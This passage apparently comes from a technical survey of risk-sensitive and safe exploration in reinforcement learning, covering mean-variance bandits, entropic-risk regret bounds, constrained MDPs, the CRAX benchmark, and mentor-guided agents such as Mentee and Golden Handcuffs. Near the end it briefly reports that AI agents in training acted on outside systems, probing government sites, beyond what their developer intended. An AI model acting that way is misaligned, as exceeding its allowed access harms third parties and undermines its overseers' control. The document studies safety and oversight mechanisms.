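(1 − f)(0.1f)² + f(0.1(1 − f))² = 0.01f(1 − f).

The risky arm's own randomness adds 0.24f. With an even split, the total variance is 0.12 + 0.0025 = 0.1225.

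The regret therefore has two parts. Let Δ be the difference between the arms' mean-variance scores, Γ the difference between their means, and f now the share of pulls on the worse arm. Ignoring small sampling errors, the average regret per round is

fΔ + f(1 − f)Γ².

The first part is the usual loss from pulling the wrong arm, and the second is exploration risk. At a risk tolerance of ρ = 2, the safe arm scores −1.0 and the risky arm −0.96, where lower is better. Pulling each arm half the time therefore loses 0.02 per round from pulling the wrong arm and 0.0025 from exploration risk. Ordinary regret doesn't include exploration risk, because an agent that maximizes only average reward loses nothing by switching between equally good arms.

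Sani and colleagues adapt the UCB rule to this objective. Their mean-variance lower confidence bound algorithm, MV-LCB, gives each arm the score

estimated variance − ρ × estimated mean − (5 + ρ)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of pulls of that arm and δ sets the confidence level. The agent pulls the arm with the lowest score. Since low scores are good, subtracting the last term makes the agent optimistic about arms it has rarely pulled. If the arms' scores are clearly different, the bound on regret per round falls roughly as log T/T, where T is the number of rounds.

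However, the correction is very large for a problem like the running example. With ρ = 2, 1,000 rounds and δ = 1/1,000², it is still 0.82 after 500 pulls, about 20 times the gap of 0.04 between the arms, so the agent splits its pulls almost evenly for the whole run. Even over a million rounds, with δ adjusted to match, it pulls the risky arm about 15% of the time.

MV-LCB has a more basic flaw when two arms have the same score but different means, as the arms in the running example do at ρ = 2.4. The agent keeps pulling both to find out which is better, although it would do better to pick either one and stay with it. The regret from switching stays near Γ²/4 = 0.0025 per round indefinitely. With the arms that return 0 and 1, and an objective that counts only variance, it is 0.25 per round. Sani and colleagues point out that a bandit problem like this exists for any number of rounds.

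Their second algorithm, ExpExp, does this by pulling all arms equally often for a fixed period and then committing to the one with the best estimated score. For two arms and 1,000 rounds, the recommended period is about 34 pulls in total. These are too few to identify the better arm reliably in the running example, but choosing the wrong arm loses at most 0.04 a round. ExpExp's guarantee is worse than MV-LCB's on easy problems, but it covers every problem, and its bound on regret per round falls as 1/T^(1/3).

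In *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, Vakili and Zhao later proved that no algorithm can improve on ExpExp's worst-case rate, which is T^(2/3) when regret is added up over all rounds. The rate for ordinary bandits is √T. Over a million rounds, those rates are 10,000 and 1,000 before constant factors. For a fixed problem with a clear gap between the arms, regret must grow at least as fast as log T, as in ordinary bandits, and they show with a finer analysis that MV-LCB achieves this. Measuring risk by mean-variance therefore forces regret to grow faster only when the arms are hard to distinguish.

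Vakili and Zhao also found that always pulling the best arm may not be optimal, even when the agent knows all the distributions. In their example, one arm has mean 0 and variance 1, and the other has mean 1 and variance 2.1. With ρ = 1 and two rounds, the first arm is better on its own, and pulling it twice gives a total score of 1. Switching to the second arm whenever the first reward is 0.5 or more improves the total score to below 0.7, because the second reward is then likely to be close to the first. The agent switches partly to make its rewards look steady, which a designer may not have wanted.

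The result also depends on measuring risk within a run. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose between the arm with reward 0 and the arm with reward 1, then always pulls that arm, has no variance within any run, although half its runs get no reward. An agent that alternates between the arms has high variance within each run but always gets the same total. A designer who worries about the final total should not penalise the alternating agent.

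### What entropic risk adds to the cost of learning

Entropic risk also makes learning harder, because a risk-averse agent's score depends heavily on rare failures. Suppose a policy earns 10 in almost every run but occasionally earns nothing. With β = −0.5, a run that earns nothing enters the average as exp(0) = 1 and a run that earns 10 enters as exp(−5) = 0.0067, so the failed run counts 148 times as much. If one run in 100 fails, the entropic score falls from 10 to 8.2, while the average return falls only to 9.9. The agent may need hundreds of runs to find out whether such failures occur, and that number grows exponentially with the size of β and the length of the run. A risk-seeking agent's score depends heavily on rare successes instead.

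Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, turned this into regret bounds. Their agent learns over K episodes of H steps each, with T = KH steps in total and rewards between 0 and 1. Regret is the entropic score lost compared with the best policy, added up over the episodes. One of their algorithms, Risk-Sensitive Value Iteration, has regret of at most about

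λ(|β|H²) × √(H³S²AT), with λ(u) = (e^(3u) − 1)/u,

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. They also proved a lower bound for any algorithm, which holds when K and H are large enough. It is proportional to

((e^(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) × √(T log T).

The entropic score always lies between 0 and H, so the exponential growth does not come from the units of measurement. Over K episodes, an agent that learned nothing could lose at most KH, so the upper bound guarantees nothing until K is enormous. For β = −0.5 and H = 10, the factor λ is a 64-digit number, while the exponential factor in the lower bound equals only 22.

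Their algorithm stores an average w of exp(β × return) and recovers the score as (1/β) log w. It explores by adding an optimistic bonus to w when β is positive. A risk-averse agent has a negative β, so a smaller w means a better score and the algorithm subtracts the bonus instead. Suppose the risky arm returned 0 on its only pull, so w = 1 and the score is 0. With β = −0.5, subtracting 0.3 from w raises the score to 0.71, so the agent chooses that arm over the safe arm, which scores 0.5. Adding 0.3 would lower the score to −0.52 and make the agent less likely to try the risky arm again.

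This agent and the one in the two-round problem both have β = −0.5, but they behave very differently. The two-round agent applies the exponential to its own beliefs and avoids the unknown arm. Fei and colleagues (2020) apply it only to the randomness in returns and make the agent optimistic about what it doesn't know. Their bonus also grows with |β|, so a more risk-averse agent gets a larger bonus for exploring. To predict what a change in β will do, a designer has to know whether the algorithm applies the exponential to beliefs as well as returns.

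The large gap between the two bounds came partly from the algorithm. In the original proof, errors could grow by a factor of e^(|β|H) at every step, which multiplies to e^(|β|H²) over H steps. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by working with the exponentials directly:

e^(βQ(s, a)) = E[e^(β(r + V(s′)))].

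For a risk-seeking agent, each step multiplies the error by at most e^(βr). Since no reward exceeds 1, the error grows by a factor of at most about e^(βH) over the whole episode.

They also changed the bonus to match. The error in the exponentials can be large at the start of an episode but is small near the end, when little reward remains. Their "doubly decaying" bonus therefore shrinks both with the number of visits and with the number of steps left. For β = 0.5 and ten steps, the part that depends on the remaining steps falls from 147 at the first step to 0.65 at the last. The new regret bound has the factor

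(e^(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H),

which is 29 for |β| = 0.5 and H = 10.

This factor stays small if |β| is no larger than about 1/H. For ten steps and β = −0.1, it is 1.7. But a β this close to zero may not change the agent's behaviour. In the running example, the agent prefers the safe arm only when β is below −0.81, and at −0.81 the factor for ten steps is about 400. These are worst-case figures, and the running example is much easier because its pulls are independent and the agent can evaluate each one separately.

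Clear differences between policies also make learning easier. In *Cascaded Gaps*, Fei and Xu (2022) proved regret bounds that grow with the logarithm of the number of episodes instead of its square root. They redefined the gap between the best action and any other because, under entropic risk, the usual differences in value don't sum to the regret. Their gap also depends on the reward the agent has already collected in the episode.

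*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) shows that the exponential data requirement isn't only a problem of exploration. It studies an agent that can use a simulator to see the result of any action in any state. The agent never has to reach a state to learn about it, and bad results in the simulator do no harm. The paper's algorithm, MB-RS-QVI, samples every action in every state equally often, builds a model from the results, and repeatedly applies the recursive entropic formula to that model.

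They prove that any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as e^(|β|/(1 − γ)) in the worst case. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. MB-RS-QVI's original guarantee had twice the exponent. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, removed the extra factor of two by analysing the same algorithm more closely. To estimate the optimal values within an error of ε, they show that it needs at most about

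SA e^(|β|/(1 − γ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²)

samples, again leaving out logarithms. With |β| = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the exponential part is 148, compared with 22,000 in the earlier guarantee. At γ = 0.99 even the improved figure is about 5 × 10²¹. The remaining gap to the lower bound is a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 at γ = 0.9, and it can be larger if the agent has to find a good policy instead of only estimating values.

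Both papers write the entropic formula with the opposite sign, so a positive β means risk-averse in them. Mortensen and Talebi note that researchers disagree on the convention. A designer who copies β from one implementation to another could turn a cautious agent into a risk-seeking one.

### The hot-stove effect

An agent with no risk preference can also look risk-averse. The greedy agent from the start of the running example compares only averages, but it abandons the better, riskier arm in two runs out of three. Denrell and March (2001) called this bias the *hot-stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, a paper about how people and organisations learn. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

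The bias arises because the agent stops pulling the risky arm if early bad luck makes it look worse than it is, so that mistake is never corrected. If early luck makes the arm look too good, the agent keeps pulling it, and its average falls towards the true mean. Over many long runs, the greedy agent's final estimate of the risky arm averages about 0.31, although the true mean is 0.6. A safe arm has no unlucky draws, so its estimate doesn't have this bias.

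The earlier argument about counts implies that the agent eventually abandons an arm with win probability p above one half with probability (1 − p)/p. If p is exactly one half, the agent is certain to abandon the arm eventually, even though both arms have the same mean. The agent stays with the risky arm in more than half of its runs only if p is above 2/3. Someone who watched many runs might conclude that the agent is indifferent between a certain 0.5 and a 2/3 chance of winning 1. An agent that really had this preference would have β = −1.39.

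Better exploration reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it. Even the agent that used the Gittins index abandoned the risky arm in 30% of runs.

Real risk aversion makes the problem worse. A greedy agent that scores its recorded rewards with β = −0.5 abandons the risky arm when the arm's average reward falls below 0.562 instead of 0.5, so a win followed by a loss is enough to make it switch. By the fourth risky pull, it has abandoned the arm in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for the risk-neutral greedy agent. With full information, both agents would choose the risky arm.

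To find out why an agent avoids an arm, a designer can give it a large number of recorded pulls from that arm and see whether it switches. The greedy agent switches to the risky arm because its estimate was wrong. The two-round agent with β = −0.5 also switches, because its avoidance was partly due to uncertainty about the odds. An agent with β = −1 stays with the safe arm because its risk setting penalizes the chance of losing even when the odds are known. More exploration won't change that agent's choice, so the designer has to decide whether the risk setting is right.

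### Seeking risk in order to explore

Risk aversion can suppress exploration, whereas risk-seeking makes the agent try uncertain arms without making it value what it learns from them. In the two-round problem with β = 0.5, trying the unknown arm scores 1.201, compared with 1.0 for the safe arm. But the agent would also choose the unknown arm with only one round left, when it can't use the information. Even when it knows the odds, this agent prefers the risky arm to the safe 0.5 for any win rate above 0.44. If the arm wins 45% of the time, the agent would keep choosing it indefinitely, losing an average of 0.05 per pull relative to the safe arm.

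It would therefore be better to use the preference only for choosing actions during training. Law (2005) did this in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, though mainly to keep a learning agent out of danger. Most exploration rules of the time ignored risk, and Law objected that for an agent in the real world "reincarnation is rarely an option". She measured an action's risk by combining the entropy of its possible outcomes with its expected immediate reward. A weighted combination of this risk and the action's long-term value then determined the probability of choosing it, and the weight could make the agent risk-averse or risk-seeking.

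In tests on grids with cliffs, risk-directed exploration could perform better during training than softmax or methods that favour actions tried rarely or not recently. But risk-directed exploration needs a model of each action's possible outcomes, which Law's agent either received in advance or learned. An agent without a model would have to encounter some of the dangers before it could avoid them.

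Distributional methods offer a simple way to seek risk, because they already estimate the spread of returns. The agent can choose actions by the mean plus c times the standard deviation. This works badly if c stays fixed, because the spread includes randomness that learning can't remove, as in the noisy-television problem. Suppose a third arm, a lottery, gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.8, compared with 0.6 and 0.49 for the risky arm. With c = 1, the lottery scores 1.2, the risky arm 1.09 and the safe arm 0.5. The agent keeps choosing the lottery even after it has learned all three distributions exactly, and its average reward per round is 0.2 lower than it would be with the risky arm.

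The fixed preference also leads the agent to collect thousands of results from the lottery and few from the other arms, so the estimates it most needs to improve stay poor. The spread of recorded returns does not always encourage exploration either. If the agent has pulled the risky arm only once and lost, the arm's recorded returns have no spread, and an agent that relies on them scores the arm at 0 for every value of c.

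*Pitfall of Optimism* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2023) criticises fixed optimism for this kind of biased data collection and proposes choosing the risk criterion at random, so that the agent is sometimes optimistic and sometimes pessimistic. In the three-armed example, suppose the agent knows the three distributions and draws c uniformly between −1 and 1 each round. It then chooses the lottery when c is above 0.65, the safe arm when c is below −0.20 and the risky arm in between. The lottery gets 18% of the pulls, the safe arm 40% and the risky arm 42%, so the agent keeps collecting data on all three.

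The random choices still lose about 0.075 per round on average, so the range of c has to shrink during training. Once the range lies between −0.2 and 0.2, every draw selects the risky arm. Cho and colleagues prove that their method converges to the optimal return, and report better results than other distributional methods on several tasks, including 55 Atari games. An agent that does not randomise c could also shrink it over time, and the lottery would lose its advantage once c fell below 0.65. Until then, that agent would keep collecting most of its data from the lottery, while the randomised agent would already have sampled all three arms.

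## Limiting what the agent may try while it learns

A risk measure changes how heavily failures count against an action, but it doesn't set a limit on how often the agent may fail. A clinic might need a rule that at most 20% of treatments may fail, however well the other patients do. The designer can add this rule as a constraint without changing the reward.

### A limit on expected cost

The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem a *cost* c, which the agent incurs alongside each reward, and a limit d on the total. The best policy maximises

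E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

among the policies for which

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Researchers have proposed many other kinds of limit, but Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, describe this one as the most widely adopted.

In the running example, suppose each loss on the risky arm counts as a failure, and the agent may fail in at most 20% of rounds on average. The safe arm never fails and the risky arm fails 40% of the time, so the agent may pull the risky arm in at most half the rounds. The best policy pulls each arm half the time and earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55 a round. It has to mix the arms because always pulling the risky arm would break the limit and always pulling the safe arm would earn only 0.5.

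Programs usually look for such a policy by turning the limit into a penalty. The *Lagrangian* of the problem is

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d),

where the *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks a λ of zero or more to make this score as low as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can raise λ and lower the score without end. If the policy keeps to the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves the expected reward. Maximising the score against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

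If the agent pulls the risky arm in a share f of rounds, the Lagrangian per round is

0.5 + 0.1f − λ(0.4f − 0.2) = 0.5 + 0.2λ + (0.1 − 0.4λ)f.

If λ is fixed below 0.25, the score rises with f and the agent always pulls the risky arm, and if λ is fixed above 0.25, it always pulls the safe arm. At exactly 0.25 every mix scores 0.55, so the agent has no reason to prefer the half-and-half policy, and therefore no fixed penalty singles out the best policy. The value 0.25 is still useful for measuring how much reward is lost to the limit, since allowing one more failure per 100 rounds would raise the average reward by 0.0025.

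An entropy bonus breaks the tie by making the agent choose each of the two equally scored arms half the time, which happens to be the right policy here. If the limit were 10%, the agent should pull the risky arm a quarter of the time, and the penalty that produces this share depends on the temperature.

Most programs adjust λ during training instead. After each round or batch of rounds, they set

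λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)),

where η is a step size, so the price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.01, and the agent always pulls the arm that scores better at the current λ. To keep the numbers simple, let the program use the true failure rates. The agent pulls the risky arm for about 125 rounds, while λ climbs by 0.002 a round to 0.25. After that it switches back and forth between the arms, and the share of risky pulls settles at one half.

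Two problems remain. The policy in use when training stops always chooses just one of the two arms, so the designer has to average over many recent policies to get the mix. The agent also fails about 50 times in the first 125 rounds, twice the limit of 25, and never makes up for the excess. A larger η would shorten this phase, but in bigger problems the policy takes time to respond to a new λ, and large steps make λ swing too far in both directions.

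### Limits that hold during training

A limit that applies only to the final policy doesn't count those 25 extra failures, which matter a great deal if each one is a patient whose treatment failed. *Online* limits, which hold while the agent is learning, are harder to meet because the agent doesn't yet know the failure rates. To keep expected failures at 20% from the first round, it has to allow for the possibility that the risky arm always fails, so it can pull that arm only one round in five. After 60 wins in 100 pulls, a cautious estimate of the failure rate (two standard errors above the average) is about 0.5, so the agent can pull the arm in 40% of rounds. That share approaches one half as the estimate improves.

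*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports the cost of collecting data separately from the cost of the final policy. Its method, COX-Q, explores optimistically but restricts exploratory actions so that their cost stays near or below the cost limit. On simulated robots with a speed limit, COX-Q kept training costs close to the cost limit, while each of the other methods had higher costs on at least one task. The other methods' low costs on the humanoid robot were misleading. They almost never broke the speed limit, but only because their robots couldn't walk fast enough to reach it.

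A designer must also decide whether the limit applies to average or actual outcomes. *Safety by Design* (2026) allows the cost that the agent actually incurs in each round to exceed a threshold only with a small probability. If that probability is 5% for whichever arm the agent picks, the agent can never pick the risky arm, because that arm fails 40% of the time no matter how much the agent learns about it.

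*Conservative bandits* use a different kind of online limit, which compares the agent with an existing policy. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, motivate it with a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. If the default arm has mean μ₀ and the agent may give up a share α, then after every round t the arms it has pulled must satisfy

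sum of their means ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t.

Suppose the safe arm is the default and α = 0.1. Each safe pull earns 0.5 and the limit requires 0.45, so the pull adds 0.05 to a *budget*. The agent doesn't know what the risky arm earns. A pull of it might earn nothing, which would use 0.45 of the budget, so the agent can try it once after nine safe pulls. With α = 0.01, it would need 99 safe pulls first.

The Conservative UCB algorithm applies this idea in every round. It finds the arm an upper confidence bound rule would pull, then calculates what the budget would be after that pull, using a pessimistic estimate of each arm's value. It pulls that arm if the budget would stay at or above zero, and otherwise pulls the default.

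With their simplest confidence intervals and a 0.1% chance of error, the pessimistic estimate for the risky arm stays at zero for about 118 pulls, assuming its average stays at 0.6. Until then, the agent explores in only one round in ten. As the estimate rises, the agent's earlier risky pulls also count for more, and the budget recovers. After about 2,500 rounds, including about 1,760 pulls of the safe arm, the agent never has to pull the safe arm again. The limit lowers its total reward by about 176 compared with an unconstrained rule using the same intervals, which would have pulled the risky arm throughout. The intervals also allow for noisier rewards than these arms give, so tighter ones would reduce the loss.

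The 20% failure limit permanently lowers the reward per round by 0.05. The conservative limit only delays learning, because the better arm satisfies it easily.

Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB has regret of at most about

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where n is the number of rounds, K the number of arms besides the default, and L a slowly growing logarithmic term. The first part is the usual regret and the second is the price of the limit. A simpler algorithm, BudgetFirst, pulls the default arm until it has saved enough to cover the worst possible exploration, then explores freely. Its worst-case regret is the usual regret *multiplied* by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here. If exploration could lose 100 in total, for example, BudgetFirst would begin with 2,000 safe pulls.

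They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra loss of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the limit applies only to the last round. But the guarantee is loose for small problems. In the running example, the detailed version of the bound allows a regret of about 8,300 over 10,000 rounds, whereas an agent that never left the safe arm would lose only 1,000.

Their simulations included arms with the same means as the running example, 0.5 for the default arm, 0.6 for the best alternative and 0.4 for the other three. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as ordinary UCB. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had lower regret but broke the limit in the early rounds. Not knowing the default arm's mean made little difference. If an adversary can choose the rewards, the proven bound on the regret added by the limit rises to about KL²/(αμ₀)², and Wu and colleagues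 leave open whether a better algorithm could lower it.

This version of the limit uses mean rewards, so a run of bad luck doesn't count against the agent. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives. Even an agent that knew the risky arm's mean would then need 0.45 in reserve before each pull, in case it lost. One win adds 0.55 to the reserve, which covers the next loss.

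Both versions let the agent use reward from earlier good rounds to offset losses from experiments. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) instead requires the expected reward in *every* round to exceed a threshold with high probability. The agent can explore only if the threshold is below what the default arm earns. With a threshold of 0.45, for example, it could pull an unknown arm with probability up to 0.1 in each round, but with a threshold of 0.5 it could never pull one.

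### Returns and violations in a recent benchmark

*CRAX* tests constrained methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The tasks include crossing an arena full of hazards and moving under a low ceiling. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps with ten random seeds. They counted a final policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

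| Method | How it treats cost | Tasks with the highest safe reward, of 24 | Share of tasks safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier and damps its swings | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while over the limit | 8 | 71% |
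| FOCOPS | Limits cost in each small policy change | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Stops improving reward while over the limit | 3 | 58% |

PPOCost's fixed penalty worked on most of the easiest tasks, but kept the agent safe on only a quarter of the hardest ones. PPOLag was the most reliable, though it often earned little reward. The amount of reward given up for safety varied a lot between tasks. In one sample episode in the arena, an agent trained with CRPO steered around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for a PPO agent that went straight through them.

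An agent can also be safer than it needs to be. In a separate comparison, SACLag, an off-policy method with a multiplier, had a cost of only 5.4 in the arena task and 0.4 in a task with a speed limit, but earned less reward than PPOLag on both. On the low-ceiling task, SACLag earned more than PPOLag (4,988 versus 2,719), and both stayed within the cost limit.

Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of the methods throughout training on a humanoid speed-limit task. All four were safe by the end, but only FOCOPS had been safe all along. P3O learned fastest on average across the easiest tasks, but it also broke the limits most. On the humanoid task, its excess cost, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. A designer who cares about harm during learning would therefore rank these methods differently from one who looks only at the finished policies.

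The ranking by reward is also sensitive to tuning. On a block-pushing task, FOCOPS initially ranked first, and three other methods earned rewards between 25 and 34. Reducing an ordinary PPO setting, the limit on how far each update can change the policy, raised the three methods' rewards to about 81 and put them ahead of FOCOPS.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. The running example has the same pattern around a failure limit of 40%, the lowest limit that allows the risky arm. Lowering that limit to 30% reduces the reward by 0.025 a round, and raising it to 50% doesn't increase the reward.

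On two of the arena tasks, all four methods clearly broke the limit during training, because the agent had to learn what was unsafe before it could avoid it. Breaking the limit in a simulator does no lasting harm.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The cliff-walking agent goes back to the start after a fall. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so every mistake is recoverable. Suppose instead that the two-armed bandit gains a third arm, which gives no reward and destroys the machine, making all later rewards 0. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 pulls this arm with probability 1/30 in each round, and has about a 3% chance of avoiding it for 100 rounds.

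Reducing ε over time delays the problem. With ε = 1/t, the agent survives 1,000 rounds with a probability of about 7% and a million rounds with a probability of 0.7%, and it is certain to destroy the machine eventually. With ε = 1/t², it has a 54% chance of surviving for ever, but it makes so few random pulls that it can also stay on the safe arm for ever. (These figures assume that its non-random choices never pick the fatal arm.)

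A cleverer exploration rule can't escape this conflict if it has to work everywhere. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved this for agents that are certain to become optimal in every *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any accuracy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Write V for the expected discounted future reward under the agent's policy, scaled so that a reward of 1 for ever is worth 1, and V* for the best value anyone could achieve from the same position. The agent is

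- *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V* − V tends to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment, and
- *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of V* − V over time does so.

In the two-armed example, an agent of the strong kind pulls the risky arm with a probability that tends to 1. An agent of the weak kind only needs its share of risky pulls to tend to 1, so it can still run long experiments if they become rare enough. Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its *current* position, so an agent that has destroyed the machine counts as optimal, because no policy could earn anything from there.

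The theorem also needs the *No Heaven* assumption. In the true environment, the agent's value must not approach 1, so the agent can't collect almost the maximum reward forever. The running example satisfies this because no policy averages more than 0.6.

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. The agent therefore either is destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction, an outcome Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities to cause the event may continue but become rare.

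For the proof, suppose the agent presses a certain button 99 times and then never again. Consider a second computable environment, identical to the true one until someone presses the button for the 100th time, after which every reward is 1. Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the two. In the second environment, pressing the button is worth 1, while by the No Heaven assumption the agent's own policy is worth less. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there. Any agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments must press the button again, and the same argument applies after any number of presses.

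Cohen and colleagues extend this from single actions to plans of any length. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Since it must keep repeating the plan as long as the opportunity recurs, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

### Whether a weaker guarantee is enough

A real agent doesn't need to be optimal in every computable environment. A clinic, for example, doesn't have to consider the possibility that the hundredth dose of a useless drug will cure everyone forever. If the designer rules out such environments, the proof no longer applies.

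Cohen and colleagues themselves show that an agent can reasonably stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most

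(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore gives up. If the action starts paying at step 1,000, it will never find out. The agent that used the Gittins index made the same kind of bet when it abandoned the better arm in 30% of runs.

The reply seems right for most practical systems, because they run for a limited time and their designers know a good deal about the environment. But it doesn't make exploration safe. Whether a Bayesian agent avoids the fatal arm now depends on its prior, and a poor prior can lead the agent to choose that arm. Cohen and colleagues also had in mind more general agents that act in the real world and can't rule out any computable environment beforehand. For those agents, a designer who gives up asymptotic optimality still has to decide what to require instead.

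Another option is to make the harmful event inaccessible. The theorem allows this, and the loss can be small. As Cohen and colleagues note, nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. Training an agent in a closed test environment applies the same idea, but only works if the environment stays closed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice within three months in 2026 after its agents acted on outside systems in ways it had not intended. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October after fixing flaws in its test environments and blocking internet access (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

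### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent that can't tell in advance which experiments are fatal can leave the choice of experiments to a mentor, such as a human expert or an older program. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, *Mentee*, that explores only by handing control to a mentor. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as it avoids the disasters the designer is worried about.

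Mentee has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and it usually takes the action with the highest expected return under those beliefs. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, measured by the KL divergence between its beliefs after watching the mentor and its current beliefs. For a bandit arm with an unknown win rate and a uniform prior, one pull is expected to provide 0.193 nats of information. After 60 wins in 100 pulls, the next pull is expected to provide about 0.005 nats.

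A single step may reveal little even if a long demonstration would reveal a lot. Mentee therefore adds up the expected information from demonstrations of every length m, giving longer ones less weight:

Σ over m, Σ over k < m, of [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (c/m) × information gain}.

Here c sets how readily the agent explores, and k is how many steps ago the demonstration would have started. Counting demonstrations that started earlier makes the agent likely to let the mentor finish. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability.

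Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability tends to 0 and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot forever. Once it has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it correctly predicts the results of the mentor's policy, so it would notice if its own policy were earning less and change it. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that the discount schedule keeps Mentee's effective horizon bounded.

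If the mentor in the running example tosses a coin to choose between the safe and risky arms, it averages a reward of 0.55. Mentee learns about both arms by watching and ends up always pulling the risky one, which averages 0.6. If the mentor always pulls the safe arm, Mentee is guaranteed only 0.5. Mentee never needs to pull the fatal arm to get either guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including one that used Thompson sampling. Those agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

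The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee had a mentor who knew the traps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so when Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly and enter a trap that it predicts is harmless.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) extends the protection to the agent's own choices. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, for some large L. After a long run of ordinary rewards, it therefore believes it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new.

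Let L be 99, and suppose the safe arm reliably gives 0.5. The agent believes an unfamiliar arm has a 99% chance of giving 1 for ever and a 1% chance of giving −99 for ever. That arm is worth 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, so the agent keeps choosing the safe one. The agent is maximising expected return, although its behaviour resembles a strong aversion to risk. Its caution comes from an imagined loss that experience can't rule out for new actions.

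Two triggers hand control to a mentor. The safety trigger applies when the agent's own estimate of its best achievable value falls to −1 or below. With L = 99, this happens if the agent sees at least a 2% chance that every later reward will be −99, whatever it does. The mentor then acts for one step, and the agent checks again. The random trigger provides exploration. At step t it applies with probability t^(−1/3), and a mentor chosen at random takes over for

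ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

These periods grow because a mentor's strategy may pay off only after a long time.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps controlled by mentors tends to zero, but it falls slowly under the schedule in their proof. With γ = 0.99, a random takeover at step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the next starts about 100 steps after it ends, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. At step one billion, their share is still about a quarter. The safety trigger adds only a limited number of mentor-controlled steps over the agent's whole life.

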